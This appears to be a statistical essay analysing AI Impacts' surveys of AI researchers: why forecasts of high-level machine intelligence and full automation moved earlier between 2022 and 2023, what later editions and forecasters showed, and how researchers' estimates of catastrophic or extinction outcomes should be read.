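Suppose nine people think HLMI will take 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 50 and 100 years, and a tenth answers "never", which the 2023 analysis recorded as 100,000,000 years. The plain mean is about ten million years. Without the two lowest and two highest answers, the mean is about 24 years. An ordinary test on the plain means would mostly compare how many people answered "never" in each survey.

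The test statistic is the difference between the trimmed means divided by its standard error:

*T* = (trimmed mean in 2022 − trimmed mean in 2023) / standard error.

For HLMI, the difference was 12.5 years and *T* was 4.96, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 years. Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap version of the test, which repeatedly resamples the answers to estimate how large *T* would be by chance. They reported a *p*-value of 0.0001.

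The test uses only answers from the fixed-probabilities framing, where respondents give a 50% date directly. This discards half of the answers, but it means the result doesn't depend on fitted curves.

| Milestone | Fall in the trimmed mean | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 years | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| FAOL | 37.5 years | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| The job respondents named as among the last to become automatable | 31.7 years | 4.5 to 59.0 |
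| AI researcher | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 years | −2.7 to 2.4 |

These are differences in waiting times, so a group that expected the same date in both surveys would show a fall of a little over a year. This hardly matters for HLMI, but it weakens the evidence that respondents brought forward their dates for retail salespeople and surgeons, because both of those intervals include a fall of one year.

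The result for FAOL is also less precise than the published fall from 2164 to 2116 suggests. The interval runs from 13 to 62 years, so there is little doubt that the forecast wait became shorter, but the size of the change is very uncertain. The estimate of 37.5 years is smaller than the 49-year fall in the published horizon, partly because trimming removes the most sceptical answers, which strongly affect a date so far away.

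### Smaller movements in the narrow tasks

The forecasts for narrow tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both editions, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. On average, the 50% year moved 1.0 year earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years across tasks. (Grace and colleagues give a standard error of 0.18, but that standard deviation would normally imply about 0.35 for 32 tasks. The average shift is distinguishable from zero with either figure.)

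Yuen's test gives similar results. The trimmed mean fell for 27 of the 32 tasks, and for seven of them the confidence interval excludes zero. But part of each fall again reflects the fourteen months that passed between the surveys. Writing a bestseller is the only task whose entire interval, 2.4 to 9.7 years, exceeds that gap. When AI Impacts announced the results, it reported that the wait for a bestseller had dropped by more than half, moving the forecast to about 2030.

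These results are imprecise because few people forecast each task. Each respondent received four of the 32 tasks in 2022, so each task could have had at most about 90 answers, and only about half of those were in the framing that the test uses. A task's forecast date could have moved by two or three years without the test detecting it.

Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 were still later than in the first edition. They don't explain why they compared only 18 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 questionnaire. Over those seven years, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved 14 years earlier, while their dates for most of these smaller achievements moved later. Both changes are hard to explain if respondents thought of the tasks as steps toward HLMI.

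### Why distant dates moved further

Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a task forecast to be eight years away can't move 13 years closer. The 2023 forecasts gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years.

People who come to expect faster progress should also take more years off a long wait than off a short one. Someone who now expects AI to advance one and a half times as fast as before would cut every wait by a third, so a 9-year wait would become 6 years and a 135-year wait would become 90. The two main forecasts fit this pattern well. The expected wait for HLMI fell by 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the expected wait for FAOL fell by 35%, from 142 years to 93.

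The two shifts also look alike when measured in probability instead of years. A straight line between the published 10% and 50% points of the 2022 forecast gives HLMI the following chance of arriving by 2047:

10% + 40% × (2047 − 2029) / (2060 − 2029) ≈ 33%.

The same calculation for FAOL by 2116 also gives 33%:

10% + 40% × (2116 − 2050) / (2164 − 2050) ≈ 33%.

The 2023 forecast gives 50% in both cases, a rise of about 17 percentage points. The real rise is probably smaller, because the 2023 curves flatten as they climb, and if the 2022 curves did too, they were above the straight line. The FAOL date moved more than three times as far as the HLMI date because the FAOL curve climbs so slowly that a modest change in probability moves the date by decades. A rise of up to 17 points is a considerable change in opinion, but it sounds less dramatic than dates moving 13 or 48 years earlier.

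Faster expected progress doesn't fully explain the shift, however. If the waits for the tasks had also fallen by about 36%, a task seven years away in 2023 would have been eleven years away in 2022. The waits fell by only about two years on average, including the year that passed between the surveys.

Respondents did not shorten every long forecast in 2023. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that respondents that year put AI proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals 22 years away, almost as far off as HLMI. The trimmed mean for this task was practically the same in both editions, with an interval of about seven years either way. A cut proportional to the one for HLMI would have been roughly ten years. This forecast may have had less room to fall, because by Alexander's count it had already moved 29 years closer between 2016 and 2022.

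The remaining difference may come from how people make the two kinds of forecast. Someone who knows how well robots handle cloth can use that knowledge to estimate when they will fold laundry, and a new chatbot doesn't change the estimate much. Nobody has comparable knowledge of when machines will do everything, so that forecast may rest on a general impression of how fast AI is moving. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this, because forecasts for several tasks had moved earlier since 2016 while the forecast date for human-level AI had hardly changed.

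### Whether a different mix of people answered

In 2023 AI Impacts added four publication venues to the two it had used before, NeurIPS and ICML. If the forecast moved earlier because authors at the new venues expected HLMI much sooner, authors at NeurIPS and ICML would still give a date near 2060.

The four venues added in 2023 explain little of the shift. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 answers from respondents at the two original conferences with those from the new venues, and the 50% years differed by 0.25 years for HLMI and 6.3 years for FAOL. It is unclear from their table which group gave the earlier dates, but even if the new respondents did and had completely replaced the others, they would account for only about 6 years of the 48-year shift in FAOL. Among the occupations and tasks, the difference exceeded a year only for beating professional testers at Atari games (4.5 years)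 and telephone banking (1.3 years).

The mix of respondents could have changed in other ways, even at the same venues. The strongest known influence on the HLMI date is where people took their first degree. In 2023, those who took it in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did, and they made up 39% of the HLMI respondents whose region is known. A gap of that size can't explain the 13-year shift, because even if nobody in 2022 and everybody in 2023 had taken their first degree in Asia, the date would have moved by only about 11 years. The gap was much wider in 2016, at 44 years between Asia and North America. If it was still that wide in 2022, a rise of ten percentage points in Asia's share might have moved the date by about four years.

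The $50 payment in 2023 could also have changed who replied, mainly by attracting researchers with little interest in the future of AI. If these researchers expect HLMI later than enthusiasts do, the payment would have made the forecast later, but the forecast became earlier. The payment could have caused that change only if less interested researchers expect HLMI sooner, and there is no obvious reason to think they do.

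The rise in the completion rate, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023, seems to explain little of the shift. It could have contributed if sceptics gave up on the 2022 survey less often than others did, but only if people gave up before reaching the questions about dates. The published counts suggest that few did. In both years, 62% of respondents gave usable answers about HLMI. For FAOL, the share was 27% in 2022 and 28% in 2023. If many more people had quit before these questions in 2022, the 2022 shares should be lower than the 2023 shares.

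Interest in the topic is harder to rule out as an explanation for the shift, since researchers who expected rapid progress may have been keener to reply in 2023 than in 2022. The share of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about the timing of HLMI stayed steady, which makes a large influx of enthusiasts less likely. But the 2023 survey could still have drawn more people who were impressed by ChatGPT and had not thought about the timing for long.

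In both surveys, respondents estimated how likely it was that technological progress would accelerate dramatically after HLMI. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report median estimates of 20% within two years and 80% within thirty years, in both 2022 and 2023. The median estimates that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within those periods were also unchanged, at 10% and 60%. If the 2023 sample had contained many more people with dramatic expectations of AI, these medians would probably have been higher. However, respondents favour round numbers, so a small change might not show up in the medians.

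### Changes in the questionnaire and the analysis

AI Impacts made "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" in 2023, but the questions about occupations still came before the one about FAOL, which is probably the part of the order that matters most.

If some other change in question order had made respondents more optimistic, it should have affected neighbouring questions similarly. In each survey, the same people forecast dates for truck drivers and AI researchers, a few questions apart. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast wait for truck drivers did not change, while the wait for AI researchers fell by 22 years. An order effect seems unlikely to explain that difference. This evidence is indirect, however, and to measure the effect properly, AI Impacts would have had to give some of the 2023 respondents the questions in the 2022 order.

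The analysis also changed slightly. Re-running the 2022 answers with what Grace and colleagues describe as small code changes and improvements to data cleaning moved the forecast from 2059 to 2060. This widened the gap between the two editions by a year, so the revision does not explain the shift.

The team also entered a larger number for "never" in 2023 than in 2022, but that could only have made the 2023 forecast later. Yuen's test, a more general check on the analysis, uses no fitted curves and discards extreme answers. It still shows a fall for HLMI about as large as the one in the published forecast for the same framing, which fell from 29 years to 17.

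### Chance

Chance is unlikely to explain the HLMI result. Its *p*-value of 0.0001 means that, if opinion had not changed, a difference this large would appear in about one in ten thousand pairs of surveys. Grace and colleagues ran 39 such tests. About two should fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, but 13 fell below it, all showing a shift towards shorter waits. A strict correction for 39 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0013, and only the HLMI result is still below it.

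The results for occupations need more caution. The forecasts for FAOL, AI researcher and the hard-to-automate job all fell sharply, but the same people gave all three. About 200 people answered the FAOL question in 2022, roughly half of them in the framing that the test uses. If that group happened to include slightly too many sceptics, all three forecasts would have been too late in 2022 and would have seemed to drop together in 2023.

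There is some sign of this for FAOL. Its 50% year was 2138 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. If the 2022 figure was too late by chance, part of the 48-year fall in 2023 only corrected that error, and the 22-year difference between 2016 and 2023 may be a better guide to how much opinion changed. For HLMI, however, the 2022 date was almost the same as the 2016 date, so a chance error in 2022 would have had to cancel out a real change since 2016.

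### ChatGPT and the public letters

The remaining explanation is that researchers actually came to expect HLMI sooner, and they had several reasons to reconsider. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the preprint Grace and colleagues also list GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing AI Chat and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude. In 2023 many researchers signed a public letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, another saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, or both.

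If the new language models changed people's minds, forecasts for language tasks should have moved more than forecasts for other tasks. Eleven of the 32 tasks mainly involve text or speech, such as translating, transcribing, answering questions and writing essays, and their trimmed means fell by an average of 2.7 years. The trimmed means for the ten tasks that involve games or robots, such as playing StarCraft, folding laundry and assembling LEGO, fell by an average of 1.0 year, about what the passage of time alone would produce.

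The forecasts for occupations fit the same pattern. Language models are more useful for selling things and writing code than for driving trucks, and the forecasts for retail salespeople and AI researchers moved earlier while the forecast for truck drivers did not change.

This is perhaps the best evidence that researchers were reacting to events. If the 2023 sample had contained more optimists, or if the new order of questions had made people more optimistic, the forecasts for laundry and truck driving should have moved as well. The pattern isn't perfect, since the expected wait for a two-legged robot that could outrun people over five kilometres fell by 3.5 years, more than for most language tasks. The grouping was also made after the fact and rests on small samples, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

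The letters are a less likely cause. They were mainly about danger, so if they had swayed many respondents, or persuaded worried people to take part, concern should have risen along with expectations of progress. Instead, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 48% to 38%. The letters may still have made it more respectable to name an early date. The survey results don't show whether researchers learned something from ChatGPT or noticed that their colleagues had started to talk differently.

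Researchers also did not report a sudden acceleration in their own work. Grace and colleagues found that 60% of the 2023 respondents thought their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. If respondents had based the new HLMI date on their own research, that share would probably have risen more. It seems more likely that most were responding to the same few famous systems as everyone else. That would make their forecasts less independent, and averaging many forecasts helps less when they share the same error.

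### Whether individuals changed their minds

The 2022 and 2023 surveys used separate samples, so the difference between their averages doesn't show that any particular researcher changed their forecast. It is also a net figure, which could be the same whether everyone shortened their forecast moderately or a minority shortened theirs drastically while a few people lengthened theirs.

The 2019 survey gives reason for caution about inferring individual changes from such averages. Zhang and colleagues could follow 49 people from 2016, and that group's combined forecast moved 14 years later, while the results for the separate 2016 and 2019 samples hardly differed. The 14-year change may have been noise.

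Turnover could also have moved the average, as new authors entered the field and older ones dropped off the list. For a rough estimate, suppose that half of the 2023 respondents were new to the list and that everyone else still gave HLMI a 33% chance by 2047, as the straight-line estimate for 2022 implies. The newcomers would then need to give it a 67% chance to bring the average up to 50%. If they were a smaller share of respondents, they would need to give it an even higher chance.

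A gap that wide between newer and more established researchers should be visible within the 2023 survey, but time in the field had no significant effect on the HLMI forecast. The groups compared were small, though a difference between 33% and 67% would still be hard to miss. Time in the field isn't quite the same as being new to the list, since a veteran can publish at one of these venues for the first time. Still, turnover alone is unlikely to have caused the shift, and many researchers who would have given a later date in 2022 probably gave an earlier one in 2023.

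Direct evidence would have to come from people who answered both times, and few of them would have comparable answers because each survey assigned questions at random. Of the 738 respondents in 2022, perhaps half qualified again the next year, and if a quarter of those replied, there would be about 90 repeat respondents. Around 35 of them would have received the HLMI question twice, and only about 18 would have seen it in the same framing. In 2022, AI Impacts avoided this problem by giving people who had taken part in 2016 or 2019 the questions they had answered before. Doing the same in 2023 for the 2022 respondents would have provided several times as many matched pairs from the period in which the forecast moved most.

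## What has happened since the 2023 survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, fourteen months after the 2023 survey. The forecast year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2023 survey and the one before it. If that shift was a passing reaction to ChatGPT, the forecast should have moved later again by the new survey.

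### The 2024 edition

The results took a long time to appear. In the FAQ that AI Impacts posted on 31 October 2025, Grace still described them as "coming soon". AI Impacts published them, apparently in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The words "sooner than we thought" suggest that expectations did not move back to later dates, but the subtitle doesn't give the size of the change or identify the earlier forecast.

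Respondents to the 2024 edition had again published at top AI venues, and AI Impacts describes the methods of all its surveys as very similar. The sample was 43% smaller than in 2023, so random error would be about a third larger on a question that went to the same share of respondents. AI Impacts calls the 2024 edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 edition and the London survey of summer 2024 were both larger. AI Impacts may have carried the phrase over from a description of the 2023 edition.

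At least one forecast did not move earlier. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem in about 2054. The 2023 forecast for a similar task was 27 years, or 2050. The four-year difference could easily be noise, because only about 140 people answered this question in 2024 if the same share of respondents forecast each narrow task as in 2023. Todd's median may also be a different statistic from the 50% year of an averaged curve. Still, there is no sign of a large move towards earlier dates, which fits earlier editions, where forecasts for HLMI and for single tasks moved separately.

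Because of the delay, people kept using old figures. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods, still gave 2047 as the researchers' date for HLMI, two and a half years after they had answered the survey. The 2024 results were already about 21 months old when they were published, and AI had advanced a great deal in that time.

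### Why the missed 10% dates prove little

The 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. That year ended without HLMI, which is consistent with the forecast because it gave that outcome a 90% chance.

Suppose a reader was equally confident in the 2016 forecast and in a sceptic who had ruled out HLMI by 2025. The sceptic gave the actual outcome a 100% chance and the survey gave it 90%, so the reader's confidence in the survey should become

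0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%.

Confidence in the survey has fallen by three percentage points. If the rival had instead been an enthusiast who gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2025, confidence in the survey would have risen from 50% to 64%. The fact that HLMI had not arrived by the end of 2025 is therefore strong evidence against people who were sure it was imminent, but very weak evidence against the survey.

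The next such dates are 2027, from the 2023 edition, and 2029, from the 2022 edition. If they also pass without HLMI, that will be only slightly more informative, because all three forecasts concern the same event. Checking the accuracy of 10% forecasts requires many of them, about different events, to see whether roughly one in ten comes true. The arrival of HLMI by the end of 2027 would be much more informative, because it would favour a 10% forecast over a 1% forecast by a factor of ten.

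Full automation of labor (FAOL) is even harder to test. The averaged curve from 2016 reaches 10% in 2036, but according to the medians that Grace and colleagues published, the typical respondent thought FAOL would take 50 years, until 2066, to become 10% likely.

### The forecast for a famous mathematical problem

Narrow tasks provide better tests because AI has already done some of them. The clearest case since 2023 is the task of solving a mathematical problem. The survey question gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example, seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

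If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the 2023 forecast was about 24 years too late. If it doesn't, the hundreds of other results still make it seem likely that AI will solve a comparable problem within a few years. Even if that took until 2030, the forecast would have been 20 years too late.

The amount of human guidance could also matter if the task is to solve such a problem without human input. But the survey asks when a task becomes feasible, so AI could reach the milestone before anyone publishes an unaided solution.

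A 50% year of 2050 still left some chance of an early solution. The exponential curve used in earlier examples gives a rough idea of how much. With a 50% point 27 years away, the chance of success within three years is

1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7%.

For the 2024 respondents, whose 50% point was about 29 years away, the chance within two years is about 5%. These figures are approximate because individual respondents' curves may have had other shapes. But when an event with a 7% chance happens, it is much stronger evidence about a forecast than when an event with a 10% chance doesn't happen. Suppose a reader had equal confidence in the survey and in a rival forecast that gave such a solution a 50% chance by 2026. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the reader's confidence in the survey on this question should fall from 50% to about 12%.

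The respondents were not unusually cautious. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters on several measures, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. On the exponential curve, the 2024 respondents gave it almost the same chance.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly collects forecasts about AI, were more optimistic on average but deeply divided. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, in 2025 a quarter of these experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. The exponential curve for the 2024 ESPAI respondents gives about 32% by 2040, so their typical view was close to that of the panel's more sceptical experts.

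This task attracts attention because AI seems to have solved a famous problem decades early. People write less about tasks that AI still can't do, so a fair score for the 2023 edition would cover all 39 tasks, including those for which the forecast date has passed without success.

### What one early success implies for HLMI

HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task. If *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ* are the dates at which they master each task, then

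*T*(HLMI) = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*).

Early success at one task brings HLMI nearer only if that task might have been the last one machines mastered. Suppose someone expected machines to master mathematics in 2050 and home repairs in 2060. If machines mastered mathematics in 2026, this person would have no direct reason to change their HLMI date, because they would still expect home repairs to take until 2060.

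More oddly, the 2023 respondents had forecast a later date for the mathematical problem than for HLMI itself. Those who really thought such problems would be among the last tasks machines could do should now expect HLMI sooner. Others may conclude only that they misjudged which tasks are hard for machines.

The recent results in mathematics are also an indirect reason to expect HLMI sooner. The methods behind them may help with other tasks, and a forecaster who underestimated progress in one area may have underestimated it elsewhere. The strength of this reason depends on how closely progress in mathematics is tied to progress in tasks such as repairing a roof, and the surveys provide little evidence about that.

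### How forecasters did over eighteen months

Todd's article examines more broadly whether experts underestimate AI. He concludes that almost everyone did over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

Most of these experts were members of LEAP, which Todd also joined in August 2025. The only ESPAI forecast he discusses is the one about the mathematical problem, so his conclusion does not cover the ESPAI dates for HLMI.

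| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
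| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were more optimistic than most, so the typical expert was further off. He gives two reasons for his errors, and both could apply to the people who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024.

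Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and these forecasts underestimated progress because the new trend continued. The 2023 survey took place before the faster trend began, and the 2024 survey while it was still unclear whether the trend would last.

His other mistake was adding when he should have multiplied. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, a forecaster might expect it to gain two points each period and reach 12% after four more. If the score is doubling each period, it will reach 64% in that time. The doubling has to slow as the score nears 100%, but by then the linear forecast is far too low. Someone judging AI's mathematical ability from its first few correct answers could easily make this error.

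The forecasters underestimated some things, but most expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have done quite well by taking their predictions for the next six months and allowing six to eighteen months instead.

This mixed record is a reason to suspect that the survey's dates for HLMI are too late, but it doesn't show by how much. The largest forecasting errors were on tests made up of well-defined problems with checkable answers, where AI has improved especially fast. HLMI also requires machines to do work that is physical or hard to score, and to do it more cheaply than people. The stable employment figures don't show that HLMI is far away, because its definition ignores adoption.

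### Comparing forecasts of different things

LEAP also asks about the long term, but its milestones differ from HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that LEAP's median expert predicted AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That prediction is about how much AI will affect society. AI could have such an effect without being able to do every task, and machines could reach HLMI before the effect appeared if employers adopted AI slowly.

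LEAP also asked its panel to consider several scenarios for AI and predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each was the closest match to reality. For the scenario of "rapid" progress, the average answer was 23%. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that this was not the probability of rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report in November 2025. The two quantities can differ a lot. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, even though they all expected another scenario to be the most popular.

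*AI 2027* is a detailed story about a rapid transition to general AI. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the story, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. At that pace, something the story places three years ahead would take 3.3 to 4.3 years. But he notes that the story describes the path its writers considered most likely, which is not the same as giving a date by which general AI has a 50% chance of arriving.

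The difference can be large. An earlier example fitted a gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 to someone who gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. The most likely moment of arrival on such a curve is

(*k* − 1) × *θ* = 0.5 × 16.9 ≈ 8.5 years.

One person could therefore honestly write a scenario in which HLMI arrives in eight or nine years and also tell AI Impacts that it has a 50% chance of taking more than twenty. Comparing a scenario's date with a 50% year from the survey would exaggerate how much the scenario writers and survey respondents disagree.

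Other recent surveys of researchers are about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Some may favour this because they think HLMI is close, and others because they are concerned about the risks of existing systems, so the result doesn't show whether researchers' predicted dates for HLMI have changed since 2024.

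## What respondents said about benefits, dangers and safety research

The surveys include a question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity, separate from those about when it will arrive. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes. In the AI Impacts questionnaire, these range from "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other three are good on balance, roughly neutral and bad on balance.

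AI Impacts asked everyone this question, and in 2023 respondents had to answer it to continue. The question received 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023.

| Answers about the long-run impact of HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% | 9% |
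| Share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |

### Hope and worry in the same answer

Researchers still leaned towards optimism in 2022, but less strongly than in 2016. On average, the 2022 respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 50% and, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the two bad ones 31%. The 2016 averages were 57% and 23%.

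In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of these net optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Multiplying the two figures for optimists shows that about 33% of all respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones but still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In total, 58% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance, so more than half of that 58% were net optimists.

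Seniority made little difference to how respondents judged the risk of an extremely bad outcome. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the chance at 5% or more, as did 56% of those with at least 10,000. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

### How a mean can fall while the median stays put

A median of 5% means that at least half of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more, not that 5% of researchers expect one.

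Suppose that five people answer in each of two surveys:

| | Chance each person gives to an extremely bad outcome | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey | 0%, 2%, 5%, 15%, 48% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| Later survey | 0%, 2%, 5%, 8%, 30% | 5% | 9% | 20% |

The two most worried people have become much less worried, which lowers the mean and the share of people who answered 10% or more. The person in the middle hasn't changed their answer, so the median is the same.

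The real median hid disagreement of this kind. In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance at all, as Grace noted, while almost half gave it 10% or more. The share giving it at least 50% had risen from 3% in 2016 to 9%. If those extra 6% of respondents would otherwise have answered 5%, their move alone added at least

0.06 × (50 − 5) = 2.7 percentage points

to the mean, which is more than half of its rise from 9% to 14%.

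The fall in 2023 is too large to be explained by chance. The share giving at least 10% dropped by ten points, which is more than four times the standard error of the difference with samples of 559 and 2,704. It is less clear that researchers had become less worried, because their answers to more direct questions about extinction hardly changed.

The order of the questions may have contributed. In the 2022 questionnaire, the questions just before this one were about whether AI could suddenly speed up technological progress. At least half of the respondents answered one of them, compared with no more than a third in 2023. According to AI Impacts, half of the 2023 respondents instead considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. People who have just thought about runaway progress may find extreme outcomes easier to imagine, and the average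 chance given to extremely *good* outcomes also fell slightly in 2023. This is a conjecture, but the published data could help to test it. AI Impacts chose at random who would see the everyday risks, so their later answers can be compared with everyone else's.

### Three direct questions about extinction

The extinction questions that AI Impacts added in 2022 and 2023 were more specific. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period. Each person received at most one of them.

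| Cause and period | Edition | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

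(The text of the 2025 paper describes the last column as the share giving *more than* 10%, while its abstract has "at least". The abstract must be right. If 51% of people had given more than 10% to the question about control, the median would have been above 10%.)

Respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. When this happened in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it could be noise, since different people had answered the two questions, or the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge a specific story more likely than a general one because it is easier to picture.

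In 2023, the gap between the two means was 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error, and in the same direction as before, so it is unlikely to be noise. Naming a cause seems to raise people's estimates by enough to double the median.

The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Extinction is one kind of extremely bad outcome, so respondents should have given it no higher a probability than extremely bad outcomes as a whole. But in 2023 the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9% when people divided 100% among five outcomes, while the mean for extinction was between 14% and 19% when they filled in a single box. The five-outcome question was only about the effects of HLMI, and a less capable AI might also cause a catastrophe, but that seems unlikely to account for such a large gap. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for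 the medians but less so for the means.

Limiting the period to 100 years lowered the mean by only about two points, so most of the danger respondents had in mind was within the next century.

No question covered literal extinction alone. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace explains that the team deliberately included disempowerment to cover events that would effectively end humanity's future even if people survived. She concedes that respondents may have given literal extinction only a small part of the total. Some mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often seem more concerned about outcomes other than extinction. Describing these results as "the risk of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

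### Did only a handful of people answer?

In 2022, 149 of the 738 respondents answered the general question about extinction. Readers may suspect that the other four-fifths declined to answer, perhaps because they thought the question silly, and that the median came from an alarmed minority.

Most respondents who didn't answer a particular extinction question never saw it, because AI Impacts assigned these questions at random. In 2023, 95% of respondents answered one of the three extinction questions, and 97% answered the question about five outcomes. Random assignment is a less complete explanation for 2022, when the two extinction questions together received 311 answers, from 42% of respondents. AI Impacts had shown these questions to only some people, and others had quit before reaching them.

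How much can about 150 answers show? For a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*].

With *p* at one half, the margin of error is plus or minus 8 percentage points when *n* is 149, and 2.7 points for the 1,321 people who answered in 2023. The number of researchers in the field makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample.

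The mean of the 149 answers was 15.7%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. This is precise enough to show that the average estimate was well above 1%, but not to detect a modest change between editions.

The median depends more on who happens to respond, because so many people choose 5% or 10%. If 47% of all researchers would give at least 10%, as in the larger 2023 sample, the true median is below 10%, but a random sample of 149 would have a median of 10% or more nearly a quarter of the time. The 2022 medians of 5% and 10% could easily have been equal or reversed with slightly different respondents. The 2023 answers are much better evidence for both medians, and they happen to agree with the earlier ones.

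### Does 5% mean 5%?

Another objection is that people are bad at expressing small probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely might write 5% to mean "very small", when 0.001% would be closer to their view. Grace raised this possibility herself after the first edition. In remarks published by AI Impacts, she said it was especially notable that scientists gave their own project a 5% chance of an outcome near extinction, but she warned that this could turn out to be a "misuse of small probabilities".

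The main evidence for the objection comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about one in twenty million.

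Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that a person who believes in a tiny risk and feels obliged to type a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. She accepts that many of the zeros and ones may stand for tiny fractions, but says that changing them would not affect the median and would barely affect the mean. She also notes that many people answered 10%, 20% or 50%. If 5% meant less than 1%, it would be unclear what those answers meant, and it would be strange if many people sincerely believed in a risk above 10% but hardly anyone believed in a risk of around 5%.

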